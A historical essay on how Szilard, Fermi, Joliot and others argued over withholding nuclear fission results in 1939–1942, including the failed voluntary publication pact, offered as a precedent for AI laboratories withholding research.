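# How physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, 1939–1942, and what the episode offers as a precedent for withholding AI research

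## Fission research and scientific publishing at the start of 1939

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium, after it absorbs a neutron. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered it in December 1938, and in the first months of 1939 physicists in Europe and the United States published their findings about it as fast as the journals would print them. By the summer of 1940 American physicists were sending their fission papers to a committee of colleagues that decided what could be published. Two years later the US government was running the work in secret. The physicists had taken the first steps themselves, without any law requiring it. Understanding why they stopped publishing, and who brought that about, has some use today because AI laboratories now withhold research of their own, and the people working there would need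 to recognise when they had reached a similar point.

Leo Szilard was the first to press for secrecy, and he pressed for it the longest. He was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, and at the start of 1939 he was in New York without a job. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had left Italy because Fascist race laws threatened his Jewish wife. He thought that publishing was part of a scientist's morality. Frédéric Joliot led the rival team in Paris, with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist who headed an institute in Copenhagen, spent the early part of the year at Princeton and brought the news of fission with him. George Pegram, a dean at Columbia who gave its nuclear group administrative support, twice had to decide whether the group should publish. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, set up the review system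 that came into general use in 1940.

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart pieced together most of the sequence below from the physicists' private papers and from interviews. The dates of the government's involvement come from the National Park Service and from a chronology in the online history *The Manhattan Project*.

- December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann find the first evidence of fission.
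- 26 January 1939: Bohr announces the discovery at a physics conference in Washington.
- 2 February 1939: Szilard writes to Joliot that it may become necessary to withhold results.
- 16 March 1939: Columbia physicists send the *Physical Review* their evidence that fission releases neutrons.
- Early April 1939: Joliot's team turns down a proposal for all laboratories outside the dictatorships to delay publication.
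- 22 April 1939: *Nature* prints the Paris team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.
- 1 September 1939: Germany invades Poland, and scientists in Britain, France and Germany soon stop publishing on fission.
- 21 October 1939: A US government committee on uranium meets for the first time.
- February 1940: Szilard finishes a paper on nuclear reactors and asks the *Physical Review* not to print it yet.
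- June 1940: Breit starts a voluntary review of American fission papers.
- June 1940: The uranium committee becomes part of a new federal body, the National Defense Research Committee.
- 18 June 1942: The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, officially begins.

### Fission and the chain reaction

A nucleus consists of positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. The nucleus does not repel neutrons, so they can enter it easily, and physicists in the 1930s fired them at one element after another. The chemists Hahn and Strassmann fired them at uranium, element 92. Scientists expected the products to be elements close to uranium in the periodic table, but Hahn and Strassmann found barium, element 56, which made no sense if neutrons could only chip small pieces off a nucleus.

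Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out an explanation over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) compares a heavy nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but uranium's large charge nearly cancels it, so the energy from a captured neutron can stretch the drop until it divides in two. If one half is barium, the other must be krypton, element 36, since the charges have to add up to 92. The halves repel each other and fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles). *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) notes that the most energetic chemical reactions involve only a few electronvolts. Frisch took the word "fission" from a biologist, who used it for cell division.

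The energy released by splitting one nucleus was not alarming by itself. Physicists at Cambridge had been splitting lithium nuclei with a particle accelerator since 1932, and each split gave off a good deal of energy. But so few of the particles hit a nucleus that the accelerator used far more energy than the reactions produced. Fission would have been a similar curiosity if every split had required a neutron from outside.

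Secondary neutrons, released when a nucleus splits, could remove that limit. There was good reason to expect some, because a uranium nucleus has a higher proportion of neutrons than middle-sized nuclei such as barium and krypton can hold, so the fragments start with too many. If the surplus neutrons split other uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the result is a chain reaction that needs no further neutrons from outside. Szilard had thought of this in September 1933 while crossing a London street, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He had spent years looking for an element that would sustain such a reaction, and had not reached uranium when he heard Hahn and Strassmann's news.

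How fast a chain reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to *k* fissions in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and *kⁿ* after *n* generations. If *k* is 2, there are about a thousand fissions in the tenth generation, a million in the twentieth, and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in the eightieth, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. At 200 million electronvolts each, the fissions of the eightieth generation would release as much energy as some 9,000 tons of TNT, and as much as all the earlier generations put together. The Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated in June 1939 that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

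If *k* is 0.9, a million fissions dwindle to about 200 after eighty generations, and then to none. If *k* is exactly 1, the reaction holds steady, which is what the operator of a power reactor wants. So a fairly small change in *k*, from just below 1 to just above it, turns a laboratory effect that dies out into a reaction that grows until something stops it.

### Why physicists raced to count the neutrons

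The value of *k* is always lower than the number of neutrons that a fission releases, because many neutrons cause no further fission. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, while impurities absorb others, as do uranium nuclei that don't split. If each fission releases two neutrons, more than half of them must cause another fission for the chain to grow, but if it releases 3.5, fewer than a third need to.

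The number of neutrons released per fission was the decisive measurement of early 1939. If it had been one or less, no arrangement of materials could have made a chain reaction grow, and physicists would have had nothing to keep secret. Experimenters could hope to lose fewer neutrons by using purer materials or more uranium, but they could not change the number that fission released.

The secondary neutrons were hard to detect because they were few compared with the neutrons that the experimenter was using to cause fission. Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, solved this by causing fission with slow neutrons and looking only for fast ones. They placed 2,300 grams of uranium oxide near a neutron source and slowed the neutrons with paraffin wax. They then compared readings with and without a sheet of cadmium, which blocks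 slow neutrons, covering the uranium. Their detector registered about 5 pulses a minute with the cadmium in place and about 50 without it. The difference of about 45 came from fast neutrons that the uranium was giving off.

To work out how many neutrons each fission released, Szilard and Zinn needed to know how many nuclei were splitting. They replaced the detector with a chamber lined with uranium oxide and counted about 45 fissions a minute. These came from the thin surface layer, about 0.13 grams, from which fragments could escape. They scaled the count up to 2,300 grams and got about 800,000 fissions a minute. After allowing for the fast neutrons that their detector would have missed, they calculated "about two" neutrons per fission, which they called only a rough estimate.

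Fermi's group, on another floor of the same building, got a consistent result by a different method. In April the Paris team published a figure of about 3.5 neutrons per fission; the true value is about 2.5. Weart writes that the Columbia estimate made a chain reaction look barely possible, whereas the Paris one convinced many physicists that it was a real prospect. Physicists still disagreed about whether anyone could build a bomb, which neither estimate settled.

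Part of the difficulty was that natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element whose nuclei contain different numbers of neutrons. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons were splitting only the uranium-235, and experiments confirmed this in the spring of 1940. Uranium-238 readily absorbs neutrons of certain intermediate speeds, usually without splitting, which leaves fewer neutrons to split uranium-235.

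There were two ways around that. One was to separate out the uranium-235, which was extremely laborious because the isotopes are chemically the same and differ only slightly in weight. The other was to leave the uranium as it was and add a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily and are less likely to be absorbed by uranium-238. Few materials slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In 1940, a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs became one of the most important results that the Americans withheld.

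### How physicists published, and what they thought of secrecy

In 1939, physicists usually published a new result first as a letter to the editor, because this was quicker than writing a long paper. The letter ran a page or two and went to the British weekly *Nature* or the American *Physical Review*. Frisch detected the fragments of split uranium nuclei on 13 January, and the letter in which he and Meitner explained fission was in print by 11 February. Two weeks later *Nature* published a comment by Bohr, *Disintegration of Heavy Nuclei* (Bohr, 1939), in which he acknowledged that Meitner and Frisch had shown him their letters in advance. Sharing results privately before publication was an ordinary courtesy, and Szilard and Zinn thanked Fermi's group for doing the same.

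Physicists at Berkeley wrote and wired to John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, asking him to publish their papers within about two weeks. They were worried about priority, the credit for making a discovery first, which a few weeks could decide in 1939. Columbia confirmed fission on 25 January, and laboratories in Washington and Baltimore did so on 28 January. Luis Alvarez of Berkeley read about fission in the newspaper during a haircut, left before the barber had finished, and saw the effect on his own instruments the next day. All four laboratories had repeated the discovery before *Nature* printed the explanation of it.

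Physicists also believed in publishing on principle. The American sociologist Robert Merton set out the principle in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He argued that findings belong to the whole scientific community and that scientists have a duty to communicate them: "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm." Discoverers keep only recognition, which depends on publishing. Merton quotes the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who had written in 1939 that modern science grew up together with "a definite rejection of the ideal of secrecy". Publishing also had a practical benefit, because scientists find one another's mistakes by reading one another's work. According to Weart, even those who felt most responsible for the uses of their discoveries thought that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it down.

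If Merton was right, anyone who asked a physicist to withhold a result was asking him to break a moral rule and give up the only reward on offer. That would explain much of the resistance Szilard met. But Merton was describing what scientists approved of, which they did not always practise. Weart notes that for centuries scientists had kept results to themselves until they were ready to publish, so that nobody could garble the work or use a hint of it to make the next discovery first. Bohr tried to do something similar for others. He heard about fission from Frisch on 3 January, just before sailing for the United States, and meant to say nothing until the European papers were published, but the news slipped out at a Princeton seminar on 16 January.

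Physicists in 1939 were familiar with secrecy that lasted a few weeks and protected an author's claim to a discovery. Szilard wanted secrecy with no end date, and an author would lose that claim if another laboratory published in the meantime. Journals could partly solve this problem by recording the date a paper arrived and printing it later, which would give the author proof of having been first. Szilard and his friends included this arrangement in the proposal they cabled to Paris at the end of March.

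## Deciding that a result is too dangerous to publish

Szilard proposed restricting nuclear research in 1935, before anyone had a result worth restricting. He knew of no element that could sustain the chain reaction he had thought of two years earlier, but he had a vivid idea of where it might lead. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that in 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities.

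### A danger with no known mechanism

Szilard's first candidate was beryllium, a light metal. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed more than the pieces it could break into, so it should have been unstable, and Szilard guessed that a neutron might make it break up. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard asked the London physicist Patrick Blackett to help him get a large piece of beryllium. Blackett replied that Szilard would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 so that Szilard could have all ninety-two elements tested.

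Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, gave Szilard an even worse reception. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard proposed a two-stage reaction in which helium nuclei would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more helium nuclei. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything. Szilard told his friend, the physicist Edward Teller, that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

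In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. He warned the government that it might lead to explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", as Weart quotes him. An inventor could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard offered his to the military. He explained his ideas at the army's research department in Woolwich in September 1935. Eleven days later the War Office's director of artillery, J. Coombes (1935), wrote that there "appears to be no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as his department was concerned. The Admiralty agreed to take the patent, which stayed secret from 1936 until 1949.

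It isn't clear what Szilard meant the patent to achieve. He said later that he had wanted to keep the idea from becoming public. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian gave the researcher Katja Grace another explanation: Szilard was trying to interest the British authorities enough that they would pay for experiments. Grace later wrote a study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. MIRI's *New report*, which summarizes the study, leaves his purpose open and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. That is a little harsh, since the patent itself stayed secret, but other people could still have the same idea. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the Soviet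 Union in 1934. Once physicists knew about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week.

Szilard's other proposal, an agreement among scientists, was more ambitious. He suggested it in a 1935 letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Scientists working on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share results in the dangerous area with one another and no one else. Szilard wrote that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

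Leading British physicists did think so. Some also suspected that Szilard wanted his patents to make money, which they considered improper. Their best reason was scientific. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about every mechanism he had in mind. Wellerstein told Grace that the patent essentially said that if one neutron could trigger a reaction that released more than one, that reaction could sustain a chain and give off a great deal of energy. No experiment had shown such a reaction. Parts of the patent relied on particles made of two or four neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. An early draft did name uranium and thorium as promising elements, but because they were radioactive, and a reader in 1934 could not have told that this line was better than the wrong ones around it.

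The conditional statement was correct, though, and physicists could have acted on it. They could have agreed in 1935 to keep publishing until someone found a reaction that released more neutrons than it absorbed, and then to stop and confer, much as AI laboratories now set capability thresholds in advance. If the sceptics were right, they would never have had to stop. But no one, including Szilard, had a plan when fission was discovered. He had spent part of 1938 testing indium, his last promising element, and it had failed. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium. On 26 January 1939, Szilard cabled to say that he wanted the patent after all.

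### What Fermi and Szilard each meant by caution

Szilard heard about fission from the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton, and wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot before they said anything in public. But he caught a cold in the rain and spent a week or more in bed, and by the time he got to Columbia, Fermi had already talked about a possible chain reaction at the Washington conference. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist who knew both men, to tell Fermi that he should keep such things secret, and Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

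Szilard and Rabi went to see Fermi, who said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard recorded this story some twenty years later, so the exact figure is uncertain. It was a guess in any case, because nobody had yet looked for the neutrons properly.

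As Szilard saw it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction because it probably would not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

Fermi was not being complacent. By one account that Weart cites, he had made a rough calculation of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. He then concluded that it would never happen, because a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons. There was indirect evidence on his side too. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction to Otto Frisch, Frisch's first thought was that uranium deposits had been lying in the ground all along without exploding. (This is weaker than it sounds, since ore is full of impurities that absorb neutrons.)

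Fermi could also have pointed to a long run of false alarms. Badash and colleagues trace them to 1903, when the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might be waiting for a detonator. By 1922 a newspaper had proposed suppressing any research that might release atomic energy. The physicist Francis Aston compared the proposal to apelike ancestors grumbling at the invention of cooking. In 1933 Rutherford called the prospect of releasing atomic energy "moonshine". Physicists had been right to ignore such warnings for more than thirty years, and in January 1939 they had only Szilard's word that his was different.

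But Szilard had a physical argument that some of the fragments' surplus neutrons were likely to escape. Fission had been discovered in Berlin, and he and Wigner believed another world war was close. Publication, unlike withholding a paper, can't be reversed. John Dunning, who led Columbia's first fission experiment, had similar concerns. He wrote in his notebook on 27 January that his group had agreed to "keep it rigorously quiet" because of the international implications.

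The uncertainty was also going to be short-lived, which I think favours Szilard more than anything else about the situation.

 

Leo Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission in one afternoon. A physicist who kept quiet in early February would have had to wait about a month to learn whether fission released neutrons.

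Bohr gave the sceptics their best argument from physics when he discussed bombs with Wigner and others at Princeton on 16 April. He argued that if slow neutrons split only uranium-235, making a bomb would mean separating out a large amount of it, and "it would take the entire efforts of a country". He was nearly right about the effort, but he wrongly assumed that no country would undertake it. Ord puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at about a thousandth of the American population, and isotope separation at about 60 per cent of the project's budget.

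### A worked example

Simple arithmetic helps to show what Fermi and Szilard disagreed about. Call the chance that the danger is real *p*, the chance that withholding then prevents the harm *q*, the size of the harm *H*, and the cost of delaying publication *C*. Withholding is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that holding back fission papers for six months does 1 unit of harm, that a German bomb would do 200, and that withholding the papers has a one in five chance of preventing the bomb. All the numbers here except Fermi's ten per cent are invented for illustration.

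| Case | *p* | *q* | *H* | Expected benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard: the danger is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.2 | 200 | 20 | 1 | Withhold |
| Fermi's ten per cent, taken as the chance of a bomb | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 | 4 | 1 | Withhold |
| Ten per cent for a chain reaction, then one in ten for a bomb | 0.01 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.4 | 1 | Publish |
| Szilard's odds, but a rival is already publishing | 0.5 | 0.005 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | Publish |

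With these values, withholding is the better choice whenever *p* is above 2.5 per cent. Fermi's figure of ten per cent is four times that, which is Rabi's point about dying. But ten per cent was Fermi's estimate of the chance of a chain reaction, not of a bomb, and he doubted that anyone would build a bomb for many years. If he put the chance of a wartime bomb, given a chain reaction, at one in ten, then *p* falls to 1 per cent and he was right to want to publish.

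At first they disagreed about *p*, in which the chance of getting from a chain reaction to a bomb mattered as much as the chance of the chain reaction itself. After experiments in March showed that fission releases neutrons, they argued about *q* instead, because the Paris team had begun to publish and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. They probably never agreed on *C* either. Fermi regarded publishing as a moral duty, and someone who believes that will see more harm in withholding a paper than six months' inconvenience.

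Even at Fermi's odds, withholding papers becomes the better choice if physicists can reconsider after a month. Suppose they hold their papers for one month while they look for neutrons, then publish if they find too few and wait another five months otherwise. The first month loses a sixth of a unit, and there is a one in ten chance of losing the remaining five-sixths, so the expected loss is 0.25. That is less than the expected benefit, which is still 0.4. This assumes that a month is long enough to settle whether a chain reaction is possible, which was optimistic, because the March experiments found neutrons but left their number uncertain.

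The formula has a weakness that supports Fermi's side. If someone sets *H* at 20,000 instead of 200, the formula favours withholding at any *p* above 0.025 per cent, a test that almost any frightening speculation would pass. Szilard's beryllium scheme would have passed it at odds of one in a thousand. When the estimate of harm is large enough, the evidence hardly matters, and physicists who had heard decades of talk about exploding planets had some reason to distrust such reasoning.

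### What other physicists thought in 1939

Few physicists were making such a calculation. Badash and colleagues studied letters, notebooks and newspapers from 1939, surveyed scientists who remembered the period, and found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge. A science magazine had connected fission with explosives by 11 February, and Oppenheimer wrote to a colleague that month that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound "might very well blow itself to hell". At a meeting of the American Physical Society in late April, Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy the area for many miles around a laboratory.

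Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone at that meeting raising a moral objection. Their examples of scientists who refused to work on the bomb come mostly from 1942 or later. They give several reasons for the lack of earlier objections. Most nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build a bomb, if anyone did, and in the meantime fission was fascinating basic research. Some who worked on it did not believe a weapon was possible but felt they had to prove that. Those who took a bomb seriously feared that Germany would get one first, which was a reason to work faster.

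Memories of these first reactions differ. Philip Morrison, then a graduate student at Berkeley, summed up his reaction as "Bombs". His classmate Robert Wilson remembered thinking of a machine for producing energy. Both were looking back decades later, so Dunning's notebook is better evidence of what a physicist thought at the time.

The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who edited the British magazine *Discovery*, gave the clearest argument against restraint. He expected people to misuse a uranium bomb, but wrote that "there is no ethical problem" because there was no secret, and every large laboratory would get the same results. He also thought it was better for America to have the bomb before Germany. In the example's terms, Snow put *p* fairly high and *q* at nearly zero.

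Nobody was also responsible for judging whether a result was too dangerous to publish. Rutherford had said in 1936 that even imaginative scientists could rarely foresee where a discovery would lead, and had proposed a government "Prevision Committee" to work out when an application might harm the public, but no such body existed in 1939. Pegram, at Columbia, did write to the US Navy that March to warn that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, though he thought this unlikely. Fermi went to Washington to explain, but the naval officers were more interested in using uranium to power submarines.

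### How the danger seemed to shrink, and then grew

The evidence first strengthened Szilard's case and then weakened it. Columbia's neutron count had made a chain reaction look barely possible, and the higher count from Paris made it look likely. Bohr's idea about uranium-235 then made a bomb look remote again, and in September he and John Wheeler, a young physicist at Princeton, published a full theory of fission that supported the idea.

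Their explanation is based on the energy that a nucleus gains when it captures a neutron. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, so a captured neutron pairs with the unpaired one and releases extra energy. That is enough to split the nucleus even if the neutron arrives slowly. Uranium-238 has an even number and gains less energy, so only a fast neutron can split it.

A moderator could still make a chain reaction possible in natural uranium, but that would give a source of power, not a bomb. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons takes too long. As Ord explains, the heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has reacted, so the bomb fizzles. The amount of uranium needed also looked absurd. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot's, published an estimate of the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. He got 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding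 layer to reflect neutrons back in.

That June, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on how to calculate a critical mass because he did not want to "draw unnecessary attention to something as delicate as that". He published it after becoming convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody was going to separate enough uranium-235. Fermi left New York that summer to study cosmic rays. By the outbreak of war, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that a bomb was impossible, and Lindemann had urged his friend Winston Churchill to tell the air minister much the same.

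Weart thinks the doubters were entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Hardly anyone had asked how much *pure* uranium-235 a bomb would need. The cost of a uranium-235 bomb is roughly the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. Bohr had concentrated on how hard the separation was and assumed the amount needed would be large.

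Frisch had moved to Birmingham by early 1940, when he and Peierls calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was "something like a pound or two". Pure uranium-235 contains no uranium-238 to absorb neutrons, so fast neutrons can sustain the chain reaction without a moderator, and the reaction can run its course before the metal flies apart. Their estimate was too low. By Ord's figures, each American uranium bomb used about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains some 70 kilograms of uranium-235. But even 70 kilograms is hundreds of times less than Perrin's estimate, and an aircraft could carry it.

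A bomb seemed impossible in June 1939 and possible in February 1940 because Frisch and Peierls had asked a different question and done the calculation, not because anyone had discovered a new effect. This time Peierls did not send the result to a journal. He and Frisch reported it in a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up a committee to check it.

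## Getting every laboratory to agree: the failed pact of spring 1939

Frisch and Peierls could keep their result secret without much help because hardly anyone else had thought of doing the calculation. Szilard was in a weaker position a year earlier. If fission released neutrons, other well-equipped laboratories could find them, so there was little point in secrecy in New York unless those laboratories kept the secret too. In a draft of his memoirs, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), Szilard wrote that he wanted to contact the laboratories in America, England and France that might think of looking for the neutrons, and have them agree to keep any such discovery secret among the three countries.

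### Szilard's letter to Joliot

Szilard worried most about Paris, partly because of a telegram that he seems to have misunderstood. In late January 1939 Halban cabled George Placzek, a physicist who had just arrived in New York from Paris, and a secretary at Columbia opened the message by mistake. Halban had written "Joliot's experiments secret", and Szilard had little doubt that this meant fission. But Weart found that Joliot did not start working on fission until late January, after Placzek had left Paris, so the telegram was probably about something else. Szilard was still right that Joliot's team was studying fission by then.

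Joliot (1937) had once offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage machine in his laboratory. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to him from a friend's address in New York. He said he was writing only because of the "remote possibility" that he would have to send a cable in a few weeks, and the letter would help Joliot understand it.

He then warned that neutrons from fission might start a chain reaction and lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York had discussed whether to stop publishing on fission and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had not decided. Szilard said he would cable if they took definite steps. He added that Fermi was running experiments at Columbia and might be the first to get reliable results, but that he would be glad to hear if Joliot got them sooner.

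Szilard had not yet proposed anything, so Joliot had nothing to accept or refuse. He did learn from Szilard's letter that Fermi was looking for the same neutrons. Two days later he also had a letter from Fermi, who wrote that he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee scientist. Fermi did not mention secrecy. Anyone who read both letters would have concluded that Szilard was speaking for himself and that Fermi meant to publish.

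The French did not reply. After weeks without a cable, Kowarski recalled, they assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. "We simply published," he said. In mid-March *Nature* printed their first note, which reported that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard had seen the neutrons himself on 3 March, while the French note was still unpublished. By the terms of his own letter, that was a good moment to cable. But Fermi had not agreed to delay publication, so Szilard could hardly ask Paris to do so.

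### A vote of two to one

German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers. Weart writes that many people took this as a sign that world war was inevitable, because Hitler had for the first time brought a non-German people under his rule. The physicists were alarmed too, but they sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day.

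A few days later Szilard met Fermi and Teller in Washington. Szilard and Teller argued for secrecy, and Fermi disliked the idea as much as ever. After a long discussion he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. Fermi arranged to ask the journal to delay the papers indefinitely, which the invasion alone had not led him to do.

Then they heard about the French note. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep, so there was no sense in refusing to publish. Szilard disagreed, because the French had reported that fission released neutrons but had not yet published the crucial number, how many it released. He also thought that Joliot would have to agree to withhold his results if Columbia kept withholding, because Columbia could otherwise read his work without sharing its own.

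Szilard was right about the number. His second reason was weaker, because the French could count the neutrons themselves and had done so within about three weeks.

Fermi and Szilard left the decision to Pegram, who took some time over it. Others at Columbia told him that restricting publication was futile and a breach of scientific custom. According to *America 1938 through November 1940*, a misunderstanding also influenced him. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois and found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew about the Columbia results. Rabi reasoned that there was no point in protecting news that had already reached Illinois. In fact, Goldhaber had heard it from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

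Szilard heard the story from Pegram, so it is second-hand, but a secret agreement could believably go wrong this way. Rabi did not know who belonged to the arrangement, so he mistook a member for a leak. He also worried that Szilard's position at Columbia would become impossible if Szilard kept holding out alone.

### How the physicists proposed to hold papers

While Pegram was deliberating, Szilard and his friends went ahead without him. One of them, the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf, was a close friend of Halban's, which gave them a way to reach Joliot. "We knew this was a hopeless thing," Weisskopf recalled, "but we thought we had to try". On 31 March he sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted together. It contained the first full version of the scheme, which would have worked like this:

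1. A physicist who has a result on fission writes it up and sends it to a journal as usual.
2. The editor records the date on which the paper arrives.
3. The editor does not print it until it is certain that printing will do no harm.
4. Meanwhile, the author sends copies of the manuscript to the cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.
5. Once the danger has passed, the journal prints the paper, and the recorded date shows who had the result first.

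Szilard had suggested private circulation in 1935, but using journals to protect priority was new. Circulating manuscripts also let physicists at the cooperating laboratories still check a result and build on it.

Weisskopf's scheme had several gaps. He set no time limit and did not say who would decide that the danger had passed, which an editor was poorly placed to judge. He also did not explain how a laboratory could join later, or what would happen if a physicist outside the group published the same result. The outsider would then get the credit at once, while the physicist whose paper was held would have to wait for the journal to print proof that he had been first.

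A recorded date was also worth less to a young physicist who needed published papers to get a job than to Fermi, who had already won a Nobel Prize and could wait for recognition. Szilard seems to have heard this complaint from younger men at Columbia, because he later suggested paying physicists who were not yet established to compensate them for not publishing.

### Who agreed, and what they gave up

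Most of the people whom Szilard's group approached agreed. On the day he cabled Halban, Weisskopf also cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett, citing a remote but "not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe" and asking whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would cooperate. Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac, the Cambridge theorist, asking him to support Blackett. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another prominent British physicist, promptly promised their support and expected the two journals to go along.

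Bohr was harder to convince. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be difficult or impossible to keep really important results from military experts, especially since the subject was already public. He agreed to join the attempt anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen not to publish anything on fission until its physicists had cabled him the results and received an answer. Apparently he did not send the letter right away.

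In the United States, the group's most urgent problem was the Carnegie Institution in Washington, where Richard Roberts had seen neutrons coming from uranium in February. These were delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments give off in the seconds after fission and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Roberts's group promised to withhold future papers. Goldhaber was already part of the arrangement, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, probably heard about it when he visited New York on 3 April.

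The most useful American recruit was John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, which received nearly every important American physics paper. Tate could delay printing a paper on fission neutrons, and if it came from a physicist nobody had thought to contact, he could put that physicist in touch with Szilard's group. In America, this partly made up for the lack of a membership list. Tate could do nothing about German journals, and in June one of them, *Die Naturwissenschaften*, printed Flügge's calculation about exploding uranium.

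Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign had "a modest amount of success", because the American, British and Danish scientists agreed and only the French did not. Even that may overstate its success, since most of those who agreed gave up very little. Bohr was a theorist, and Roberts had already published his work on delayed neutrons. In Britain, George Thomson of Imperial College decided to begin experiments on uranium only after the French had published their neutron count in late April. Only Columbia and Paris had a neutron count to withhold. Fermi had voted against withholding Columbia's, and Pegram was still undecided.

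Nor did the promises have to last long. About a week after Weisskopf's cables, Joliot had refused and the arrangement was falling apart.

### Why Joliot refused

The French cabled their first answer around 5 April. They had received Szilard's letter but never the cable he had promised. They called the new proposal "very reasonable" but said it came too late, because they had learned the week before that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

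Szilard replied that Roberts's paper was about delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Roberts's group had since promised to cooperate. He said the Americans had held their papers so far, and asked whether Joliot would hold his too or thought they should publish everything. Szilard was offering to let Joliot decide for both sides. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now. Pegram, who did not know how many others had agreed to secrecy, decided it was hopeless. Szilard cabled Joliot that Columbia's papers would go ahead.

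The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project published in 1945, that Joliot refused "apparently because of the publication of one letter in the Physical Review", a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. If that was the reason, the pact failed because of bad timing and might have succeeded if Szilard had reached Roberts a few weeks earlier.

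Smyth had some basis for this, since the French did mention Roberts in their cable. But he left out the French team's own note, published two weeks before they heard of the scheme. He also listed Fermi among the small group that had pressed for restriction, though Szilard remembered this differently.

Weart, who had Joliot's papers and his team's later recollections, found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. Like Fermi, he and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone ever built one. They thought nuclear power was much closer and hoped to develop it, but they might have trouble raising the money if other physicists published the discoveries first.

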